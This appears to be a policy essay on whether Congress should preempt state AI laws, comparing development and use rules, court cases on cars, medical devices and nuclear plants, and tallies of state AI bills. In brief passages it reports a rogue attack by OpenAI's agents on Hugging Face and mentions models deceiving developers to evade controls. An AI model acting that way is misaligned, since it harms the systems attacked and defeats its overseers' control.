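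A federal ceiling is riskier if Congress sets it before anyone knows much about the problem. In July 2026, a week after Hugging Face reported the attack, the House sponsors cut their proposed reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. If Congress had passed their June draft immediately, New York could not have enforced its 72-hour deadline until 2029, even though the sponsors proposed the same deadline within seven weeks.

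Supporters of preemption can answer that Congress could let a federal agency update the deadline or let the preemption expire. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to override certain state AI laws temporarily while it develops a lasting framework. An expiry date limits the harm from a bad ceiling, but AI can change a lot in three years. Three years before the June draft, GPT-4 had been out for less than three months.

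A federal floor can also become outdated. If Congress required every developer to run a test that later became pointless, no state could excuse its developers from it, because states may only add to the federal requirements.

### Testing different rules

Opponents of preemption often call the states "laboratories of democracy". Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues (2025) used the phrase in the Republican governors' letter against the moratorium. State legislators used it in a June 2026 letter to Congress that Americans for Responsible Innovation organised against the House draft. They argued that "freezing" their power to address AI harms would violate that principle just as new risks were appearing. Fifty-one of them had signed a similar letter against the 2025 moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

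The idea of states as laboratories for policy comes from a 1932 dissent by Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". His argument fits rules on how AI is used better than rules on how it is developed, because development rules can change a model for people in every state.

Development rules are also harder to evaluate. If Oregon regulates hiring software and Idaho doesn't, a researcher can compare job applicants in the two states. But if California required outside audits and AI accidents became rarer there, they would probably become rarer in Idaho too, because people in both states use the same models. With no unaffected state for comparison, the researcher could not easily tell whether the audits or better engineering caused the decline.

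States could still learn which rules are practical. In the reporting example, New York would receive one account of the theft after three days, and the federal government might receive another after 15. Officials could compare the two to see whether the early account was useful or mostly wrong. Doing this for 20 incidents would give Congress much better evidence for choosing a national deadline.

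### Large states and everyone else

If federal rules were only a floor, a few large states could end up setting national policy for people who cannot vote there, as the White House complains. About one American in nine lives in California, and a large developer would be reluctant to give up so many customers. Suppose Congress required two weeks of testing before a developer could release a new model, and California required two months. A developer that wanted to release its model everywhere at once would wait the full two months, so people in Ohio would get it about six weeks later than Congress had intended. This complaint is separate from the cost of complying with several sets of rules.

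Supporters of a floor can reply that if no government requires more testing, the developer decides for Ohio how much to do, and Ohioans did not elect the developer either. A ceiling has a similar defect, because it lets members of Congress from other states deny Californians a protection that their own legislature voted for. Congress could override California's rule later if it turned out to be too strict, but supporters of a floor also argue that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes, which weakens this point.

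The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. New York's three-day deadline for reporting incidents would barely inconvenience someone in Ohio and might protect her, whereas California's testing period would delay a product she wants to use. Congress could therefore let states exceed federal rules on incident reports but not on testing before release. This would give the attorneys general less than they want, since they asked for no preemption at all. Weiser, at least, might accept it if the federal tests were strict and his state could enforce them.

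## Can rules on developing AI be separated from rules on using it?

The governors' proposed division of powers depends on telling rules on developing AI from rules on using it. This is easy for most state laws. It is much harder when a law gives duties to both a developer and the business using its product, or when a business can obey a rule on use only if someone changes the model.

### Laws that govern development

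California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are clearly development laws. Both apply to companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and both put the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. The last amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

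The table lists the main terms. California's deadlines and fines come from Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, and New York's terms come from the amended act, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| **Duties of large developers** | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk; publish a report on each new model; send risk assessments to the state | The same, plus file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
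| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| **Regulator receiving reports** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach. In New York, a large developer writes its own plan, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the developer doesn't follow it.

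Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company is not a frontier developer in New York if it only uses, hosts or builds applications on someone else's model. A Buffalo bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model therefore has no duties under the act. If the governors are offering to give up state rules on development, they are offering to give up these two laws and the similar Illinois law that the American Enterprise Institute describes. The governors of those three states are not among the council's four leaders, so the leaders would mostly be offering to give up other states' laws.

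New York has already planned for a federal reporting rule. Its regulator can designate a federal law whose reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent" to the state's or stricter. A developer could then meet New York's requirement by following the federal one and sending the state a copy of each report. The FRONTIER Act, with its 72-hour deadline, might qualify, but the June House draft, which allows 15 days, almost certainly would not.

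The state laws also have gaps. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. New York's RAISE Act might not have covered it either. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The request is awkward for those who think states should not regulate development, though OpenAI may have made it only because there was no federal law to strengthen.

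Even the RAISE Act contains a rule on use. It requires large developers to manage the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally, and normally to send the state a summary of those risks every three months. A developer whose model writes the code for its next model is using AI much as any software company might. The governors would presumably count this as development, but a federal statute that left "use" to the states without specifying whose use would make a lawsuit over the question likely.

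### Laws that govern use

California's No Robo Bosses Act, or SB 947, is a good example of a law on using AI. Newsom vetoed a different version in 2025 and signed this one on 30 September 2026. It bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone. According to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), an employer that relies primarily but not solely on such a system must have a person corroborate its recommendation before acting on it. The employer must then tell the worker that it used the system and, if asked, describe the data about the worker that it used. A warehouse whose software recommends dismissing a slow packer can do all of this without the software's developer changing anything.

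Colorado has a separate law for insurers, which bars them from unfairly discriminating through algorithms, predictive models and outside data about consumers. The state's insurance commissioner can write rules on what insurers must tell their customers. An insurer that prices policies with a model answers to the commissioner, just as it would if an actuary had set the prices. If it screens job applicants with a model, the state's general law on automated decisions applies instead. This is very close to what the governors have in mind, since each state regulator keeps its own field and supervises AI within it.

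Therapy is similar because states license therapists. In August 2026, California's legislature passed SB 903, which would forbid companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots or claiming that a chatbot is a therapist. It would also require a licensed professional to review and approve AI's therapeutic decisions. Tobey and colleagues note that Illinois passed a similar law in 2025. A developer can obey the ban on claiming that a chatbot is a therapist by changing its advertising, without changing its model.

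States' use of AI in their own agencies is the least disputed area. More than 40 states introduced about 250 bills on it in 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the White House would let states keep control of which AI they buy and how they use it. But what states buy can influence how AI is developed. If Texas refused to buy any model that lacked an outside safety test, developers would have a good reason to pay for testing, even without a state regulation requiring it.

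### Colorado's duties for developers and users

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which xAI and the Justice Department challenged, would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement while litigation continued (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

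The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the duty of care. It covers software that "materially influences" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, and it divides the work between the software's developer and the "deployer" who uses it. If a landlord in Denver uses a tool that scores prospective tenants, the law works as follows:

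- **Before the decision**, the developer must give the landlord a description of the tool's intended uses, its known limitations and, as far as it knows, the categories of data used to train it. The landlord must tell applicants that software will play a part.
- **After rejecting someone**, the landlord has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role in it. The applicant can correct wrong data about herself and ask for a person to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the evidence and may not simply defer to the score.
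- **If the tool changes significantly**, the developer must tell the landlord within a reasonable time.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it before suing. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

The landlord's duties are plainly rules on use. The developer's duties are more like rules on development, because they concern what the developer must document and disclose when it sells the tool. They are mild, since the developer doesn't have to build or test the tool in any particular way.

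Congress could not easily remove the developer's duties and leave the landlord's intact. The rejected applicant is entitled to know what kinds of personal data the tool used, but only as far as the developer has told the landlord. If a federal law freed developers from having to tell landlords, the landlord might truthfully reply that he doesn't know, and Colorado's remaining rule on use would do much less for the applicant.

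Colorado's legislators kept most general-purpose models out of the law. A developer must give a landlord information only if somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for decisions such as choosing tenants. If the landlord pasted rental applications into an ordinary chatbot whose terms forbid this, the chatbot's developer would not have to give him any information, but he would probably still have to notify his applicants.

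### Laws that can require a different model

Some of California's 2026 laws are harder to classify as rules on development or use. One requires companies that build software for clinical decisions to take reasonable steps to address biases they know of or could foresee, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). A hospital in San Diego might use such software to choose patients for extra care. If the developer trained it on past medical spending, it could underestimate the needs of patients who were just as ill but couldn't afford treatment. The best remedy might be to retrain it on diagnoses. Health care is traditionally a state responsibility, but this duty falls on the developer and may determine how it builds the model.

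Companion chatbots raise the same problem. California's SB 1119, or "Adam's Law", which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators to verify users' ages, assess the risks to children and submit to independent child-safety audits. It also sets a default limit on how long a child can chat. A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, can sue the operator (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

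An operator can enforce a time limit without changing the model, by using a timer that ends the session after an hour, for example. The operator may also have to stop the chatbot from encouraging a lonely teenager to avoid his friends. It could add instructions for the model or use a second program to check its replies, but if neither works well enough, someone will have to retrain the model. One statute can therefore contain some requirements that an operator can meet without changing the model and others that may require retraining it.

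Training-data disclosure rules are also hard to classify. California requires developers to post documentation about a generative AI system's training data before they make the system available to Californians, according to a digest on Plural Policy. This looks like a development rule because it applies to developers, concerns training and holds however people use the system. Colorado requires developers to give some of the same information to businesses that are about to make decisions with their tools. A lender that learns its software's training data included nobody under 25 might decide not to use it for student loans. Congress might reasonably treat the public notice as a development rule and the private one as part of regulating lending, although both describe how a developer trained its model.

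### Lawsuits against developers

Product liability law lets people sue a manufacturer whose defective product has injured them. It is generally applicable, and states had it long before AI. The injury happens when somebody uses the product, but a claim that the design was defective concerns how the company developed it.

Suppose a chatbot in Ohio tells a man to take ten times the safe dose of his heart medicine. His family sues the developer, and their expert testifies that an extra month of training on medical questions would have prevented the mistake. If the jury agrees, the developer has a strong financial reason to add the month, even though no Ohio statute told it how to train its models. A verdict can thus influence development as much as a regulation can. Unlike a regulation, it requires the family to prove first that the design hurt someone.

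The White House wants to stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct". That would not obviously cover this case, since nobody broke the law by asking about medicine. By contrast, Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft would let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue AI developers for defective design and failure to warn, according to the National Law Review. This would create a national rule for something states now handle separately.

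Colorado's law is more precise about discrimination claims. Courts must divide the fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. If an employer buys software for scheduling shifts and uses it to choose whom to dismiss, the developer isn't liable under this provision for any resulting discrimination. Neither company can use a contract to pass its share of the blame to the other, except that a developer that has met its disclosure duties may protect itself against unintended uses. The law doesn't change ordinary product liability claims.

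### A suicide-detection rule under three tests

Suppose Ohio required by law that any company offering a chatbot to people under 18 ensure it recognises talk of suicide and responds with a crisis line number. The chatbot would have to respond correctly in at least 95 of 100 standard test conversations.

A tutoring company in Columbus offers a homework chatbot that runs on a general-purpose model from a developer in San Francisco. The company first adds a filter that looks for phrases such as "kill myself". The filter responds correctly in only 70 of the test conversations. For example, it misses a student who writes that everyone would be happier without her, and it gives the crisis number to a student writing an essay on *Romeo and Juliet*. A second program gets only 85 right. The company cannot retrain the model, so it asks the developer to. The retrained model passes, and the developer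 releases it to customers everywhere because maintaining a separate version for Ohio would be expensive.

**Judged by its target**, meaning whom the law binds, this is a use rule. Ohio has regulated the tutoring company, and the developer could legally have refused to help. The law would also bind the developer if it offered its own homework chatbot to teenagers, but Ohio could say it was regulating the developer as a chatbot operator, just as a car maker that runs a taxi service must follow the rules for taxis.

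Its **purpose** also makes it a state matter. Ohio wants to protect children from harm while they use a product, and protecting their health and safety is a traditional state responsibility. Ohio isn't trying to manage a national security risk or affect competition with China.

**Judged by its effect**, it is a development rule. The tutoring company could comply only because a developer in another state retrained its model, and students in Nevada now use the new version too.

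The target test is the easiest for a court to apply, because the judge only has to read who has the duty, but it is also the easiest for a legislature to exploit. Ohio could forbid its businesses to use any model whose developer hadn't spent two months testing it for dangerous capabilities. The law would bind only users, but it would have nearly the same effect as a testing rule for developers. The test can also lead to the opposite mistake. If Ohio had required developers to train their models to recognise talk of suicide, the law would fail the target test even though it protected the same children in the same way.

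The purpose test is difficult because nearly every state AI law is meant to protect residents. New York's legislators gave "protection of the public" as a reason for the RAISE Act. An accident that injured 60 people in Albany would be a catastrophe under that law but might not affect any other state. States also deal with national dangers without regulating AI. The same day Newsom signed SB 947, he signed a law requiring gene-synthesis companies to verify their customers' identities, which should make it harder to build a biological weapon whether or not the buyer used an AI model.

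The effect test comes closest to the White House's concern about one state setting policy for others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) makes the related point that how California implements SB 53 will matter across the United States and beyond. But the test could classify nearly any law as a development rule, since a developer may change its model in response to almost anything its customers need. The test's result also depends on engineering. If someone invented a filter next year that scored 96, Ohio's law would become a use rule without any change to its text. It might also be a use rule for one company and a development rule for another that had chosen a worse model.

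The governors, the House sponsors and the White House appear to lean towards different tests. In Stanciuc's summary of the November principles, states would govern the use of AI "within their own responsibilities", which suggests the governors care most about a law's field and purpose. The House's June draft covers laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, which is closest to the target test. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon", a reason that applies equally to any law that makes a developer change a model it sells nationwide. All three could agree that the federal government should handle development but still disagree about Ohio's law.

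### Wordings that could fix the line

Lawyers and policy researchers already classify the same statutes differently. Davis Wright Tremaine describes Colorado's new law as a framework governing the use of automated decision-making technology, as does the law's title. Digital Policy Alert's *Colorado governor signed bill concerning the use of automated decision-making technology* lists it as a design requirement whose regulated activity is AI development. Both classifications are reasonable, since the law gives duties to those who develop the technology and those who use it.

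New York's definition of a frontier developer offers one way to draw a clearer line. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. The count includes any fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model. Under this definition, the Salt Lake City hospital that fine-tunes a general-purpose model on its own patients' records would probably not be a frontier developer unless it used an enormous amount of computing power itself, so Utah could go on regulating it as a hospital. The definition works well for deciding who is a developer, but it does not settle which rules on a developer's customers are really rules on the developer.

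Colorado's definition of a developer depends on the tool's intended use. A company that builds a tool only for its own internal use is not a developer under the law. The original developer of a tool also stops counting as one if an unrelated company modifies it for a different use. A developer can limit its duties by being clear about what its product is for. But a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and a developer could keep its stated purposes vague, or forbid a use in its terms while knowing that many customers ignore them. Colorado's legislators anticipated some of this, so the law also covers marketing or configuring a tool for a covered decision, not only describing it that way.

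Congress could combine the two ideas by classifying laws according to what triggers their duties. A law would be a development rule if it applied to a model however it was used. It would be a use rule if it applied only when someone offered or used AI for a particular purpose in the state, even if complying required retraining the model. SB 53 would fall under federal authority because a developer must publish its plan however its customers use the model. Ohio could keep its suicide rule because it applies only to chatbots that companies offer to minors there. California would keep its bias rule for clinical tools but would probably lose its training-data disclosure rule.

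Under this wording, states could sometimes cause a developer to change a model for everybody. The White House would object, with some justification. The cost is often smaller than it sounds, though, because a developer can usually fine-tune a separate version for children or hospitals, which is far cheaper than repeating the original training run. Congress would also have to stop states from defining a "particular purpose" so broadly, for example as "answering questions", that it covered every use.

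### Which laws the line sorts well

The table applies the three tests to the laws above. It counts preventing large-scale catastrophes as a national purpose, although some catastrophes would be local.

| Law | By target | By purpose | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Development | Development | Development |
| California's limits on dismissal by software | Use | Use | Use |
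| Colorado's insurance law | Use | Use | Mostly use |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Both | Use | Mostly use |
| California's bias rule for clinical tools | Development | Use | Often development |
| Adam's Law | Use, unless the operator built the model | Use | Depends on the product |
| California's training-data disclosure | Development | Unclear | Development |
| A product liability suit over a model's design | Development | Use | Development |
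| Ohio's invented suicide-detection rule | Use | Use | Development |

The governors' distinction between developing and using AI works well for frontier safety laws and for laws on how employers, insurers and agencies use software they have bought. These include many state laws, among them the ones the House sponsors most want to replace. The distinction works badly for child safety, medical software and lawsuits by injured people, where the state is protecting someone in a field it has always regulated but the developer may be the only company able to fix the problem.

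The governors would also find it hard to compromise in these areas. Moore promised in the National Governors Association announcement to protect "workers, consumers and our kids", and a court that used the effect test could strike down many of the laws that do so. The governors could reduce that risk by asking Congress to list these areas in a savings clause and specify that a state law in one of them survives even if a developer has to retrain a model to comply.

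## How US law divides cars, medical devices and nuclear power

The federal government has licensed nuclear plants for safety since 1954, set safety standards for cars since 1966 and reviewed new medical devices since 1976. States kept a large role in all three fields because they regulate electricity companies, drivers and doctors. These divisions have lasted for decades, so one like the governors propose could last too, but they relied on federal institutions that mostly don't exist for AI.

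People on several sides of the AI debate use such comparisons. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) likens AI to aviation, food labelling and interstate trucking, where nobody wants the rules to change at every state border. A Fox News opinion article proposes car safety as a model instead, with the federal government handling "the highest-stakes safety issues" and states the "kitchen-table ones". R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* warns that comparisons with older industries "have their limits".

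### Cars and drivers

Under a 1966 statute, the US Department of Transportation sets performance standards for new cars, such as how well they must brake. States license drivers, set speed limits and decide what insurance drivers must carry. Honda doesn't have to redesign its cars when Ohio lowers a speed limit.

Once a federal standard is in effect, no state may set a different one for "the same aspect of performance". If the department has set no standard, this clause leaves states free to write their own. The White House's AI framework is broader, because it would stop states from regulating AI development even if no federal rule replaced theirs.

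The car statute also has a savings clause for lawsuits, which says that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". So although a state legislature can't require better brakes than the federal standard does, an injured driver can usually still argue in court that the manufacturer should have fitted them.

The clause did not save Alexis Geier's suit against Honda. She had hit a tree in her 1987 Accord while wearing a seat belt, and she sued for negligent design because the car had no airbag. Federal rules required only some cars of that year to have a device that protected people automatically, and let manufacturers choose between airbags and alternatives such as automatic seat belts. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that federal law preempted her suit, because a verdict for her would in effect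 have made airbags compulsory. The department had deliberately sought a mix of devices, partly to learn which worked best and partly because it feared a public backlash against an airbag mandate.

Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 crash while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Two members of her family, who were wearing lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. Federal rules had let Mazda install either kind of belt in her seat, but in *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), all eight justices who took part agreed that the family could still sue. The Department of Transportation had allowed lap belts mainly because it thought requiring lap-and-shoulder belts would not be cost-effective, and it was not trying to get manufacturers to use a mix of belts. The Court reasoned that many federal safety standards reflect a judgment about cost, and that if this were enough to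 block lawsuits, agencies could not set standards that serve only as minimums.

The same reasoning could decide lawsuits about AI. Suppose a federal rule let developers test chatbots either with outside experts or with automated tests. A chatbot that passed the automated tests then gives a man dangerous medical advice, and his family sues, arguing that experts would have caught the problem. If the agency had allowed both methods to find out which was better, the suit would probably fail. If it had allowed automated tests merely because experts were expensive, the suit would probably survive. In both car cases the justices gave weight to the federal government's account of the agency's aims, so a federal AI agency could prevent some disputes by stating in each rule whether it was only a minimum.

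Congress divided authority over car pollution differently. California limited emissions first, and manufacturers asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania considered rules of their own (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*). In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions standards but let only California seek waivers to keep stricter ones. Manufacturers could accept two standards but not many. A similar exception could save California's SB 53, but it would also preserve California's influence over other states, which the White House dislikes. The exception would depend on continued federal permission, and in 2025 Congress voted to cancel three of California's waivers.

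### When the driver is part of the car

A state can test drivers, fine them for speeding and take away their licences without affecting how manufacturers build cars. In a self-driving car, the manufacturer also supplies the software that does the driving. If Arizona required self-driving cars to pass a driving test, it would be licensing drivers, as it always has, but also setting a performance standard for a product. A company whose cars failed would have to change its software, probably in every state.

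In 2017 senators proposed a bill that would have settled much of this in the federal government's favour. It would have preempted state laws on how automated vehicles perform in nine areas, including how they account for applicable laws. Robohub's *The Senate's Automated Driving Bill Could Squash State Authority* warned that, on a plain reading, speeding penalties might no longer apply to automated cars. The sponsors presumably didn't intend that. The original text included a savings provision, but a committee apparently dropped it.

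The Senate bill failed, as did a House bill on the same subject. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that this was a serious mistake because earlier adoption of self-driving cars would have saved many of the more than 278,000 people who died on US roads from 2018 to 2024. Its warning about the harm of delay is fair, although nobody knows how many of those lives a federal law would have saved. Meanwhile, states have decided for themselves where the cars may drive.

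AI causes the same difficulty in other licensed occupations. A state can suspend the licence of a therapist who harms a patient. If a chatbot provides the therapy, the state has to restrict the product or make somebody change it.

### Medical devices and doctors

Until 1976, the states supervised most new medical devices as they saw fit. Doctors linked the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive that went on sale in 1970, to serious infections and several deaths. California began requiring approval before sale, and by 1976 there were 13 state statutes on medical devices. Congress responded that year by giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) detailed powers over devices and banning states from adding safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The FDA can exempt a state rule from this ban if the rule is stricter than its own or if local conditions require it.

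States still license doctors and hear malpractice cases. The FDA reviews a device for the uses on its label, but a doctor may generally use it in other ways, and state law determines whether that use was careless.

How far patients can sue manufacturers depends on how closely the FDA has examined the device. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. The FDA had let Medtronic sell the part that apparently caused the failure because it was "substantially equivalent" to older devices. Such reviews took an average of 20 hours, and the agency had told Medtronic it was not endorsing the part's safety. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue.

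In 1996, a catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The device had been through the FDA's full approval process, which took the agency 1,200 hours on average. Riegel's doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, which the label advised against, and had inflated it to ten atmospheres when the limit was eight. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law barred Riegel's claims that the device itself was unsafe, though the ruling did not protect the doctor. The FDA had judged the catheter's design and label to be reasonably safe, and a jury could not impose a different standard.

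Full approval is rare. In 2005 the FDA fully approved 32 devices and cleared 3,148 through the shorter review, so most manufacturers could still face suits like Lohr's.

Under this model, AI developers would earn protection from state law by submitting to federal review. A developer that had only published its own safety plan would deserve much less protection than one whose model a federal agency had examined for months. Bullock (2025) similarly argues in *AI Federalism* that Congress could preempt so much state law on devices because the federal rules are so extensive. He thinks licensing frontier models as the FDA licenses drugs and devices would probably be a bad idea. He may be right, but supporters of light federal rules can't also cite medical devices as a precedent for broad preemption.

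### Nuclear plants and electricity companies

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether a nuclear plant is safe enough to build and run. States decide whether its electricity is needed, how companies use land and what they charge. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress preserved state authority over the generation and sale of nuclear power. A 1959 amendment also left states free to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards".

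California tested the division in 1976, when it stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. Waste is a safety problem because it can leak, and an economic problem because a plant with nowhere to put its spent fuel may have to shut down. Two electricity companies sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

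The Court held that the federal government had taken over the whole field of nuclear safety, apart from a few powers that Congress had expressly given the states. California therefore could not have stopped construction on safety grounds. But the Court upheld the law because California said its purpose was economic.

The Court accepted California's explanation without looking very hard for another motive, even though legislators had passed the law as an alternative to a ballot measure that openly cited harm to "the land or the people". Voters rejected that measure. The Court observed that legislators may vote for the same law for different reasons, and that California could have refused each new plant on economic grounds anyway. If states misused that power, Congress could take it away.

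The Court added that a state could not regulate how companies build or operate a nuclear plant, even for reasons unrelated to safety. Two justices thought the majority had gone too far in suggesting that states could not ban new plants for safety reasons. Tarlock, in *California Need Not Go Nuclear*, agreed with the result but criticised the Court for giving little useful guidance on preemption.

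States could easily get around a purpose test for AI laws. Suppose Congress took over regulating catastrophic risk and left insurance to the states. Indiana could forbid insurers to use any frontier model until a federal agency had approved a method of testing for dangerous capabilities, and say it was worried about the cost of claims. The ban might survive under the Court's reasoning, even though it would put pressure on developers to have their models tested. Congress could prevent this by also listing actions that states may not take for any reason, such as ordering a developer to change its training methods.

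The nuclear decision could also help states on matters a federal AI law doesn't address. The commission had no authority over the economics of nuclear plants, and the Court found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had meant to leave them unregulated. A state could make the same argument if Congress regulated frontier models but gave no agency power over hiring software. The argument would fail if Congress had expressly barred state rules on hiring software.

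### What AI has and lacks

All three divisions depend on a federal agency with legal powers and expert staff. The FDA employs thousands of scientists, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial plant, as Fu and Phillips-Robins describe. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has technical staff and evaluates models for national security risks. But Congress has not given it the power to approve models or set binding standards. The House sponsors would give the Commerce Department some power over frontier developers but leave most of the checking to private auditors.

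There is no savings clause for AI either, except in bills, because there is no general federal AI statute for one to qualify.

Courts can settle disputes over who regulates AI, but they are slow. The Supreme Court decided the California nuclear case 29 years after Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act. It decided Lohr's case 20 years after the device law and Geier's 34 years after the car law. Lower courts ruled earlier but disagreed with one another about airbags and pacemakers. If Congress drew a vague line between developing AI and using it, companies and states might wait a long time to learn where it was.

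This makes it harder to follow Bullock's advice to divide authority over AI gradually, overriding narrow kinds of state law after Congress has seen their effects. The history supports his advice. Congress amended the nuclear division in 1959 and 1965, and when it stopped states from regulating airline fares and routes in 1978, it had decades of experience with both. But AI could change several times before the first dispute reached the Supreme Court. Bullock recognizes this pace and suggests that even three years of preemption may be too long. Congress could write a more precise statute than it did for cars and review it every year or two, if its members could agree that often.

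Fu and Phillips-Robins think that the case for federal regulation is strongest for model development and that separating development from deployment is a natural place to start. This is close to the governors' position. Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn companies that a national regulator may not be lenient. Critics accuse both the FDA and the nuclear commission of slowing innovation far more than safety requires.

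### A product with no single use

The FDA could judge Riegel's catheter because its label specified which arteries it was for and how far to inflate it. A general-purpose model has no such label, and the same model might help with homework and review insurance claims. A federal tester could check whether it helps people make nerve agents, which is dangerous whoever the customer is, but could not decide in advance whether it is safe for every use. Federal approval of a model should therefore displace less state law than approval of a catheter does, and passing a weapons test should not protect a developer from a lawsuit over bad medical advice.

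An approved device also stays much the same, because the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that affects safety. AI developers often revise their models, and customers can train them further. *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* examines how the House's June draft handles these changes. The draft defines development as work on an AI "model" before its deployment, including fine-tuning, and defines deployment as making a model available for use. It is therefore unclear whether the Salt Lake City hospital is developing a new model when it fine-tunes one, or changing a model that someone else has already deployed.

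Electricity may be a better comparison, since it also has thousands of uses. Bullock recounts that cities regulated it first and that states began to take over in 1907. In 1935 Congress gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales, and left retail sales to the states. The division depends on who sells to whom, not on how customers use the power. For AI, Washington might regulate developers when they supply models to other businesses, while states regulated the services those businesses sell to the public. That would work well for the tutoring company in Columbus, which buys its model from a developer in San Francisco, but badly for a developer that offers its own chatbot to teenagers, because the wholesaler and the retailer would be the same company.

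## What do differing state AI laws cost?

Supporters of preemption argue that a patchwork of state laws burdens companies and slows AI down. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, repeated this argument on 1 December, warning of higher compliance costs and legal uncertainty, but gave no figure for either. Other groups have published figures, some of them very large, but these are mostly estimates of what a strict law might cost, not of the extra cost to companies when state laws differ. If Congress replaced the state laws with an equally strict federal one, companies would save only that extra cost.

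### How many AI laws the states have passed

The totals vary because trackers define an AI bill differently. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, by the legislative tracking company MultiState, covers anything related to AI. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers only bills that could affect how private companies develop or use AI. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) has a broad count, reported in Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026), and a narrower one for the private sector, reported in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts enacted laws and keeps those on data centres separate. The highest total for bills introduced in 2026 is in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine,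 a group that lobbies for start-ups.

| Counter | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Anything related to AI | 1,208 introduced, 144 enacted | – |
| NCSL, broad count | Anything related to AI | Over 1,000 introduced | Over 800 introduced by 20 March |
| NCSL, narrow count | Bills on AI in the private sector | 589 introduced | – |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect companies' development or use of AI | 210 introduced, 20 passed | – |
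| Brennen | AI laws, without those on data centres | 159 enacted | 109 enacted by 1 July |
| Engine | Anything related to AI | – | Over 1,500 introduced |

The final 2026 total will exceed 109 laws because California enacted several more in September. Still, states were slightly behind their 2025 pace in July, when 29 had enacted an AI law, down from 39 a year earlier.

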